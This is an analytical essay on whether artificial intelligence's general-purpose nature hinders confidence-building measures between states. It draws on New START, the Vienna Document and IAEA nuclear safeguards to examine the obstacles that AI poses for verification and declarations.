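# Does the breadth of artificial intelligence hinder confidence-building measures between states?

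## What are confidence-building measures, and what is the claim about AI?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, usually voluntarily, to lower the risk that they misread one another and fight a war neither wanted. States can share information (advance notice of a military exercise), keep lines of communication open (a hotline between two leaders), or restrain their forces (a rule against dangerous manoeuvres between warships). Most of the familiar examples date from the Cold War. Researchers and governments have since asked whether similar measures could reduce the dangers of military artificial intelligence (AI). A recurring doubt is that AI is too broad for CBMs, because it spreads across whole economies and armed forces, whereas a missile is a single object in a known place.

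### The problem of misjudgement

Governments judge a rival by its capabilities and its intentions, but see both imperfectly. Suppose one state moves armoured divisions towards a border for an exercise. Its neighbour cannot tell the exercise from the start of an invasion, so it mobilises. The first state sees the mobilisation, knows it planned no attack, and concludes the neighbour is planning one. Both governments have acted reasonably on what they knew.

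*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies this problem to AI. As military power moves from hardware into software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and so may miscalculate more often. The paper also says AI could help intelligence agencies see a rival's forces more clearly, so it is uncertain whether AI would make such judgments harder or easier.

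CBMs address mistakes between states without trying to change the states' aims. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that war might come, but they shared an interest in preventing one that started by accident. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) states that CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict, and that a state may apply them selectively or use them to deceive.

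### Definitions and kinds

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines CBMs as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust. They differ from arms control, in which states agree to limit or forgo the development, possession or use of a weapon. Two states can maintain a CBM such as a hotline for decades without giving up any warheads. The UN General Assembly said in a resolution of the late 1980s that CBMs are neither a substitute nor a precondition for disarmament.

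Because most CBMs are voluntary, states can start them with little trust. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) see this as the main attraction of CBMs while governments struggle to conclude or even keep treaties. But no court enforces a CBM, and a state can drop one to protest a rival's conduct. Some have lasted anyway. Shoker and colleagues point out that after Russia invaded Ukraine, its military kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States under a Cold War arrangement.

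Marie-France Desjardins, whose 1996 study later writers on AI still use, sorted CBMs into four kinds:

- information-sharing and communication, such as hotlines and exchanges of data about forces;
- inspections and observers, such as foreign officers who watch an exercise;
- "rules of the road" for military operations, which tell forces how to behave when they meet;
- limits on readiness and operations, such as a cap on large exercises.

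UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), the full report that followed a framing paper of the same title, uses a shorter list of transparency, cooperation and constraint. Transparency measures give others information through declarations, notifications or visits. Cooperation measures build working contact through named offices that another state can reach, regular consultations, and training for states with less expertise. Under constraint measures, states refrain from certain activities. For example, the 1999 version of the Vienna Document, a European agreement, limited how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three years. Constraints are rarer than the other two types in worldwide forums, and states have mostly agreed them bilaterally or within a region.

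The two lists are similar, but they classify inspection differently. Desjardins gave it its own heading, while Puscas places visits under transparency, next to the publication of a national strategy. The separate heading is more useful for AI, because letting a foreign official into a data centre is a far larger step than publishing a document, and the breadth of the technology affects the two differently.

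The CBMs in both lists can also be divided by whether they concern what a state has or what it does. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space* (2013), agreed by fifteen government experts, including one each from the United States, Russia and China, calls these "those dealing with capabilities and those dealing with behaviours". The report does not develop the distinction, but its recommendations illustrate it. Reporting military spending on space concerns capability, while warning other states of a manoeuvre that might endanger their satellites, or of a plan to destroy a spacecraft in orbit, concerns behaviour.

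For a capability measure, states need some agreement about what to declare. This is manageable for tanks, but for AI, officials would have to decide whether to include a commercial language model on an army's laptops, or a data centre that the army rents two days a week. They would not have to make such decisions for a rule about how close a drone may fly to a border.

### Where the measures came from

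States have taken steps to calm rivals for centuries, but the term "confidence-building measures" and most of the standard measures come from the Cold War. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum creating a direct link between their leaders by telegraph cable and radio. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated how their navies behaved near each other.

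The idea then spread beyond two states. At Helsinki in 1975, thirty-five states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and invite observers, all voluntarily. Diplomats then began to use the term "confidence-building measures". The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verifiable provisions, including on-site inspection, and tied limits on troop numbers to prior notification. The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added yearly exchanges of military information. Europe took eleven years to move from voluntary notification to agreed inspection, even though states already knew how to describe the forces involved.

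Outside Europe, the record is mixed. Agreements between India and China to prevent escalation on their disputed border did not stop their armies from clashing there in 2020. CNAS judges that the agreements probably still kept the death toll down, because both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the 1996 and 2005 agreements required.

The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports the board's interim findings that participation was falling and implementation was uneven in several older CBMs, though crisis lines and launch notifications still reduced the risk of miscalculation. One of the board's examples is the UN's voluntary report on military expenditure, for which the number of contributing states has fluctuated. Military spending is about as easy to count as anything a state could declare, so some of the trouble facing CBMs is unrelated to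 the nature of AI.

### What "general-purpose" means

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use across most of an economy and most military functions. CNAS likens AI to computers and the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with discrete technologies like missiles and aircraft.

In logistics, software assigns routes and distributes equipment. If it fails, supplies go to the wrong unit, and a foreign government may never hear of it. In target recognition, a model classifies what a drone's camera sees. Puscas's 2022 paper gives the example of a model that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and passes the error on to a remote command. In early warning, a system searches sensor data for signs of an attack. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that developers have little data to train such a system on. People also tend to trust a machine's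 output too much, so leaders could take a false alarm too seriously. In cyber operations, AI automates parts of attacking or defending computer networks, and satellites can photograph little of this activity.

These systems have different users and data, and a rival would want to know different things about each. Notice of a test flight might reassure a neighbouring state about a drone, but there is no obvious equivalent for a program that plans truck routes, and no obvious reason to want one.

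AI is broad in two senses: the term covers many unlike systems, and a single system can do many jobs. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The military tasks that Shoker and colleagues list include summarising intelligence, selecting targets, labelling satellite images and automating cyber capabilities. The same base model can serve a bank or a hospital, so it is dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes. The hardware it runs on is also dual-use. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

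Variety makes it hard to write one measure that covers "AI", and the obvious remedy is to write several narrower ones instead. Adaptability is harder to address. Shoker and colleagues argue that a state's possession of the technology does not show how it intends to use it, and possession is what outsiders have usually tried to observe. A rival can learn something about what a state is preparing for from a new missile silo, but may learn very little from a new data centre.

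### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that AI's breadth makes CBMs unworkable. On this view, states have not agreed on what to declare, an outsider with access could not tell military from civilian use, and evidence good enough to reassure a rival would also reveal too much.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, comes close to this position. It accuses both Washington and Beijing of a category error in their AI statements of July 2025, saying they treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability. This is an objection to arms control, and it would need a further step to apply to CBMs, most of which do not count or cap anything. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* comes closer. It argues that AI's general-purpose status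 makes it inherently difficult to show that a developer's or user's activities are benign, and that proving this may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. But it also calls finding ways to do so an urgent priority, which suggests that Brundage does not consider the task hopeless.

The weak form of the claim is that breadth rules out some kinds of CBM but not others. Breadth greatly weakens measures that need a count, or an inspector who can tell a military workload from a civilian one, but has much less effect on measures that rely on communication or agreed conduct. Shoker and colleagues are closer to this view. After describing the problem with possession, they recommend that states exchange the results of tests on their models.

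At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, which Puscas summarises, some government delegates worried that AI has no clear definition and is not one discrete technology, which might hinder further CBMs. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. This is a good reply on definitions but a weaker one on observation, because states can track a satellite whatever its owner calls it, and nobody can track an AI model that way. Puscas also reports that after 2013 there were lengthy attempts to agree on how to implement the space measures, but the process stalled overall, and commercial operators began to define their own best practices in the meantime.

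Factors other than breadth could also explain why CBMs for AI are difficult. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) thought CBMs on the Cold War model were unlikely to succeed without adaptation. They stressed that AI is new, and that states that have not yet fought with a technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. The same would be true of a new but very narrow weapon. Shoker and colleagues add that states join a CBM only if they see the risks in the same way, and rivals often do not.

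### Why verification does not settle it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state does what it declared or promised. AI's breadth makes this harder. Daley's article concerns a demanding case, an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every large training run and submit to monitoring. Such an agreement would be worth little if neither side could check the other's compliance.

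Many CBMs need much less verification. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up the hotline, which required no inspections, even though they failed that year to agree on the inspections needed for a complete ban on nuclear tests. A leader who uses the hotline finds out at once whether anyone answers. Notice of a missile launch is nearly as simple to check, because other states can watch for the launch. The 2013 experts wanted other parties to be able to confirm that a state was applying a measure, but confirming that a notice arrived is far easier than confirming that a state has no hidden programme. They held that CBMs complement the verification of arms control agreements but cannot replace it.

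Unverified measures can be unreliable, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Its members are supposed to report on their laboratories and research programmes, but according to Puscas's 2024 report, few do so consistently, and some send in wrong information through haste or poor coordination between agencies, which can create the doubts that the forms are meant to remove. The problem may be worse for AI because, as Shoker and colleagues note, lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing. If nobody can check what AI a state possesses, a declaration of its holdings is worth very little. Its voluntary reports on how it tests its systems also lose some of their value, but the hotline loses almost none.

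## What made nuclear and conventional measures checkable?

Inspectors have sometimes checked states' declarations very closely. American inspectors have stood beside Russian missiles and counted their warheads, and international inspectors weigh the uranium in civilian fuel plants. Of the cases below, only the Vienna Document, which covers conventional forces, is strictly a confidence-building measure. New START was an arms control treaty, and states accept nuclear safeguards under treaties. But all of them depended on declarations that outsiders could test, and people doubt that outsiders could test declarations about AI.

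### Strategic arms: New START

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic offensive arms, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

The negotiators chose units that an inspector could see. For missiles, a "warhead" meant a reentry vehicle, the casing that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Inspectors counted the casings regardless of what was inside, so if the United States had put conventional warheads on these missiles, they would have counted towards the nuclear limit too. Neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. The two governments therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *The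 New START Treaty* calls this figure arbitrary. A heavy bomber can carry far more than one warhead, but the rule worked because both sides used it.

They also settled when an object began to count. A silo counted once workers had installed and closed its door, and a missile once it first left the factory. The check itself had four parts:

1. Twice a year, each side declared its total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. A shared database gave the location and serial number of individual missiles.
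2. Between declarations, each side notified the other when a missile moved or changed status, and at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a State Department fact sheet from 2012, put the notifications exchanged so far at more than 2,300.
3. Satellites watched from above. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide missiles from them at test ranges, although it could still keep missiles under cover at their bases.
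4. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice. Their hosts told them how many reentry vehicles sat on each missile there. The inspectors picked one missile and counted. The hosts could drape the reentry vehicles to protect their design, provided the inspectors could still see how many there were.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. Both used all 18 in 2011. Ten missiles a year is a small sample of a force of several hundred, but a state that had loaded extra warheads could not know which missile the inspectors would choose. The inspectors also had few places to cover. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 in four countries under the treaty's predecessor, START I.

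*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report by Amy Woolf, explains that the United States considers a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden warheads would not have counted as militarily significant, so the standard did not require certainty.

New START also dealt with some equipment that could serve either a nuclear or a conventional role. The United States had B-1 bombers that no longer carried nuclear weapons, and it did not want them to count toward the treaty's limits. It agreed to convert them, give them a distinguishing feature recorded in the database, and show the result to Russian officials. It had also refitted four ballistic missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, and Russian inspectors could return to confirm that nobody had changed them back.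 In both cases the two states created a visible difference between the nuclear and conventional versions. This works for an aircraft or a submarine because refitting it takes time and leaves traces.

### What remained when the inspections stopped

The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia never let them resume. On 28 February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin made resumption conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data. It also refused Russian inspections of American bases, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

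The suspension shows how much satellites could verify without inspections. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials reported high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But they could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have slightly exceeded that limit for part of the year. Satellites can locate a missile but cannot show how many warheads are under its nose cone. The officials added that even full inspections would have left some uncertainty.

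The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia had offered the previous September to keep to the limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records a Russian statement of 11 February that Moscow would respect the limits as long as Washington did. Six days later a senior American official said he knew of no agreement to do so, RFE/RL reported. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date and announced no arms control talks.

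The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* points out that several Cold War agreements against miscalculation stayed in force after New START ended, including a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. These agreements are simpler than New START and place no limits on arsenals.

### Conventional forces: the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document covers troops and heavy weapons in Europe and parts of Central Asia. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have revised it several times, and the latest full edition is from 2011. Each year they exchange data, including the location and main weapons of their units.

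Under the 2011 edition, a state must also notify the others 42 days or more before an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. If the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must invite observers too. Similar thresholds apply to armoured vehicles and artillery. The 1999 limit on the largest exercises, one every three years, still applies.

States tightened the rules for announcing military exercises in stages. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 asked for 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice to 42 days, and the 1992 edition of the Vienna Document lowered the threshold again to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. States could keep tightening the rules because the things they counted, such as tanks, were still recognisably the same in 1992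 as in 1975.

A state that suspects an undeclared exercise can ask to inspect. Under the 2011 rules, it names the area and sends its request between 36 hours and five days before its team expects to arrive. The host must reply within 24 hours and, barring exceptional circumstances, may refuse only if it has already accepted three such inspections that year. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to survey the area from the ground and the air. They may bring cameras and binoculars, but the host can keep them out of sensitive installations. Other states can also make shorter evaluation visits to compare a unit with its entry in the yearly data.

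States can also avoid the document's requirements by staying below its thresholds. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just under the level at which they would have had to invite observers. Some Western officials put the real figure several times higher. The document also exempts exercises called without warning to the troops involved from the 42-day notice, and Russia held many of these in the decade before 2022.

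The Vienna Document failed its most important test in February 2022, when Ukraine invoked its clause on unusual military activity and asked Russia to explain the forces near Ukraine's border. Russia had 48 hours to answer and, according to Kyiv, did not. It invaded less than two weeks later. Commercial satellite images had shown the build-up for months, so other governments knew roughly what was there. They disagreed about its purpose, which they could not determine by counting tanks. Some proposals would now extend the document to military AI, although a count of tanks would be the same with or without AI in them.

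### Nuclear material: international safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the most relevant measure for AI because nuclear technology is also dual-use. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects civilian nuclear activity in most countries.

Inspectors can distinguish uranium for power reactors from uranium for weapons because the two are generally enriched to different levels. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent. The IAEA classes everything at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched. Uranium-235 emits radiation at a known energy, so an inspector can measure the enrichment level by holding a gamma-ray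 detector against a container. Inspectors also wipe surfaces in a plant and send the cloths to laboratories, because even dust particles too small to see keep the enrichment level of the material they came from. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, a site where Iran had declared 60 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations.

The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each type of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The thresholds are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. At a reactor grade of 4 per cent, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 would mean nearly two tonnes of uranium, which is hard to remove unnoticed and would still need further enrichment.

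The routine check resembles a stocktake. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. The operator divides the plant into accounting areas and records whatever enters or leaves each one. Periodically, often once a year, staff take a physical inventory, and inspectors weigh, measure and sample some of the items themselves. They then compare the books with the stock:

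material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 400, ships 380 and ends with 1,017. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. Scales have errors and material sticks to pipes, so the gap does not necessarily mean theft. Inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. Between visits, the agency's cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

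Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Civilian uranium can also be closer to weapons grade than its enrichment percentage suggests. By the time uranium reaches 20 per cent, an enrichment plant has done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. For this reason the agency aims to detect a diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium.

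A stocktake covers only what a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 suggested that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but the agency could not make the government explain the discrepancy. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

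Iran shows how detailed estimates of a nuclear stockpile can be and how quickly they can go out of date. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That uranium contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which still could not confirm months later where the material was.

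### The conditions behind the checks

In each case, the states had agreed what to count, and the definition did not have to be perfect. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, and the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards is an estimate. Even for missiles, the wording was disputed. Critics asked whether missiles carried on railway wagons would escape New START's limits, because its protocol defined a mobile launcher as "self-propelled" and a wagon is pulled by a locomotive. The Congressional Research Service thought that other clauses covered such missiles, and the United States and Russia had a joint commission to settle such questions. The greater difficulty was that some weapons were not counted at all. New START left out warheads in storage, shorter-range nuclear weapons, and new Russian systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

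The unit also had a physical signature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that nuclear checks all rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. Its example comes from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but its warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. A physical signature is probably the condition that matters most, because without one, states could agree on a unit and still be unable to check whether a declaration was true. Proposals to monitor advanced chips like fissile material are attempts to give AI a physical signature.

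Inspectors had a manageable number of places to visit, and those places changed slowly. The number ranged from 35 Russian missile sites to the roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations that the IAEA oversees worldwide. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year when New START began. An American who monitored its missile factory at Votkinsk under START I called the work very monotonous, because months could pass without a missile to inspect. Rules that took years to negotiate still fitted the weapons when they came into force. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrast this with AI, which may have changed before a negotiation ends.

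Governments can make a technology open to inspection without owning it, if they have enough legal control over its owner. They own their missiles and tanks, so they can open them to inspection without anyone else's permission. Private companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA visits, but the state licenses the operator, requires it to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and answers to the agency for the result. More technologies could be brought under this kind of legal control than could be state-owned.

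Each regime also kept some things off limits. The covers on New START's reentry vehicles hid the design of the warheads, and the Vienna Document lets hosts close sensitive sites. States accepted inspections partly because they could show what they were willing to reveal without exposing the secrets next to it. Inspectors could not establish what a government intended to do with weapons it had honestly declared. Every check on the ground also needed the host's continued consent. By March 2023 Moscow had stopped cooperating, although Russian missiles were as easy to count as they had been a month earlier.

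Each condition can become a question to ask of any other technology:

| Condition | New START | Vienna Document | Nuclear safeguards | Question for another technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Missiles, launchers, reentry vehicles | Troops, tanks, other heavy weapons | Kilograms of nuclear material, by type and enrichment | Can rivals agree what to count? |
| Physical signature | Strong for missiles; warheads need a close look | Strong for tanks, weaker for troop numbers | Strong: weight and radiation | Can an outsider measure the difference that matters? |
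| Few sites | 35 in Russia | Many units, but large exercises are rare and visible | About 1,300 locations worldwide | Can inspectors cover the places where it could be? |
| Slow change | A few new missiles a year | Same main categories since the 1990s | The physics does not change, though stocks can grow quickly | Will the rules still fit when they take effect? |
| State ownership or control | State-owned | State-owned | Often private, under state licence | Can the government make the owner admit inspectors? |

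## By what steps does breadth make trust harder to build?

A technology can be broad and still cause diplomats little trouble. Ships carry grain, oil, passengers and guns, yet the great powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships. If AI's breadth makes trust harder to build, it must do so through particular obstacles. Five are plausible:

- **No agreed unit:** states cannot say what they should declare.
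- **Low distinguishability:** outsiders cannot tell military from civilian use.
- **High integration:** an inspection exposes much besides its target.
- **Spillover:** help with safety or testing makes a rival's weapons more reliable.
- **Many owners:** private firms hold much of what a state would have to declare.

The ideas of distinguishability and integration come from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. The paper is about arms control, so its conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to CBMs, which usually require less of states.

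### No agreed unit

Suppose two navies agree to tell each other every year how many AI systems they operate. One has installed the same ship-recognition model on 200 small boats. It could report one system, because there is one model, or 200, because the model runs on 200 boats. The other navy uses AI to schedule engine repairs and to filter sonar, and has to decide whether to count either. Both could report honestly and still produce figures that can't be compared.

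Specialists have the same difficulty. Puscas, in *AI and International Security* (2023), mapped the risks of AI for a UNIDIR project on CBMs and found it hard to draw clear boundaries between categories. Militaries use AI in both planning software and vehicles, and some systems keep learning while others stay fixed. Other researchers had divided the subject by type of harm or by the stage of development at which a risk appears. Even "autonomy" has no settled meaning. Shoker and colleagues describe it as a spectrum and suggested in 2024 that states make its definition the subject of an early CBM. But Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, finds that some international talks on military AI have stagnated, with delegates discussing definitions with little result.

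On its own, this obstacle is probably the least serious of the five. Two navies could agree on an arbitrary unit, such as a boat, just as New START counted each bomber as one warhead. But that rule worked because an inspector could recognise a bomber. If the navies agreed to count copies of a model that recognises ships, neither could find the other's copies, so the definition would help them very little.

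### Low distinguishability

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes, which they illustrate with older technologies and which also apply to AI:

- **Physical characteristics.** Warships of the 1920s had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked. A chip that runs a targeting model looks the same as one that runs a translation service.
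- **Development pathways.** Shipyards built warships by a special process and mass-produced merchant ships. An army and a bank can start from the same foundation model.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. Later it put its missiles in hardened silos, and American analysts could tell the two apart. A military AI model can sit in an ordinary data centre.
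- **Conversion speed.** A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Developers can adapt a general model to a new task without rebuilding a factory.

Engineers are as hard to classify as civilian or military as chips are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how British officials complained in 1921 that conscription let France draft skilled mechanics from civilian trades into its air force whenever it needed them. A software engineer who improves image recognition for a farming company could do the same work for a military drone.

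Inspectors can sometimes distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology even when they look alike. Vaynman and Volpe place nuclear technology in the "hard to distinguish" group, but an inspector inside an enrichment plant can measure the uranium. In a data centre, an inspector sees the same racks of servers whatever they are computing. Vaynman and Volpe expect that separating military from civilian AI would require access to the systems' inner workings, though engineers have proposed ways to monitor chips and training that would require less access.

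Probability theory shows what this does to a rival's beliefs. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds of military use before seeing new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the observer thinks that evidence would be if the use were military than if it were civilian. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

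An analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a neighbour's new site belongs to a weapons programme. Satellite photographs then show a hardened silo. The analyst would expect to see one at 90 per cent of weapons sites and, because some civilian structures look similar, at 10 per cent of civilian sites. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the analyst's estimate rises to 50 per cent.

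Now suppose the site is a data centre and the evidence is a large order of advanced chips. The analyst would expect such an order at 60 per cent of military data centres and 50 per cent of civilian ones, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Suspicion rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. It would take about twelve independent pieces of evidence this weak to raise suspicion as much as the silo did, and real evidence is seldom independent.

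Reassurance, the purpose of CBMs, is just as difficult. An analyst who puts the chance of military use at 50 per cent would lower it to 10 per cent after seeing something nine times likelier under civilian use, but only to about 45 per cent if it were 1.2 times likelier. A government with nothing to hide could therefore open its data centre to foreign visitors and reassure them very little. Because such weak evidence barely changes beliefs, the hostility that two states bring to a negotiation matters more than it would with missiles.

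### High integration

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since a cheap technology spreads further. They argue that inspections of a highly integrated technology reveal more. Other equipment may share the technology, so a weakness found in one item may also exist in many others. The technology also tends to be near other things a state would want to hide.

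Suppose two states ban armed drones and let inspectors visit civilian drone factories to check that none are making them. The inspectors would also learn how many unarmed military drones the host could produce in a war and which factories an enemy should bomb. They might also pass a valuable power system design to a competitor at home. Opening a nuclear plant to inspectors is safer because it reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

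Coe and Vaynman found that Britain had the same worry in the early 1930s. France wanted inspections to enforce a general limit on arms, and the Admiralty objected that inspectors would see how low British stocks of war material had fallen. Officials wanted to hide this weakness, rather than any plan to break the limit, because Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany and they feared the French would stop believing in the guarantee.

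In Iraq, the same kind of secrecy contributed to a war. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where he slept were plausible hiding places. The CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he still had weapons.

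An inspector checking AI could meet similar refusals. To confirm that a destroyer's software does not choose targets by itself, a foreign officer might need to see what data the ship's sensors supply and when the crew can intervene. An enemy would want the same information before attacking the ship. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse to disclose even limited information about their algorithms. The rival would then have to guess whether the refusal was meant to protect the ship or hide a violation.

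### When a deal can exist

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, and they built a mathematical model to find out when it prevents an agreement. In the model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to stop it. Arming and responding to it are both expensive, so the two would do better with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the second offers it better terms in their dispute. If the second state relies on its own spies and satellites, the deal can hold only when:

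δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. One round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The gain *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if the rival caught and punished it. The discount factor *δ*, a number below 1, gives future payoffs less weight than present ones.

The left-hand side is what the cheater could lose. *S* is the total the two states save by having a deal, and also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The cheater loses the reward if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the arming fails and the rival detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*.

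A deal therefore needs a minimum chance of detection, and the minimum rises with the temptation to cheat. For battleships, which took years to build in open yards, spies could reach it. Where spies cannot, the first state has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may help its rival fight. Past some point the rival would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. So the condition for a deal with inspections is:

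detection needed to deter cheating ≤ detection the inspected state can safely allow

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors need a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. The two states can agree if inspections that thorough would show only the banned weapon, but not if the host's other defences become vulnerable once the chance passes 40 per cent. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

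Breadth affects both sides of the condition. When military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to have the same chance of detecting a violation. When the technology is also highly integrated, each close inspection reveals more about the host. Both effects lower the chance of detection that a host can safely allow. If a state can also convert civilian systems to military use quickly, secret arming is more likely to succeed, so the minimum chance of detection required rises.

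For AI, the difficulty may be greater than the model implies. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never produces a false alarm. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because the monitoring state might punish a rival that had complied. With AI, false alarms seem likely, since an outsider could easily mistake a commercial project for a military one.

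The condition is much easier to meet for many CBMs, however, because a state gains little by breaking a promise such as one to announce its drone trials. A promise to declare every military AI model is closer to arms control, because a state could gain a good deal by leaving one out.

Negotiators can also change how much an inspection reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower checks. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Designers of technical monitoring for AI are looking for similarly limited checks.

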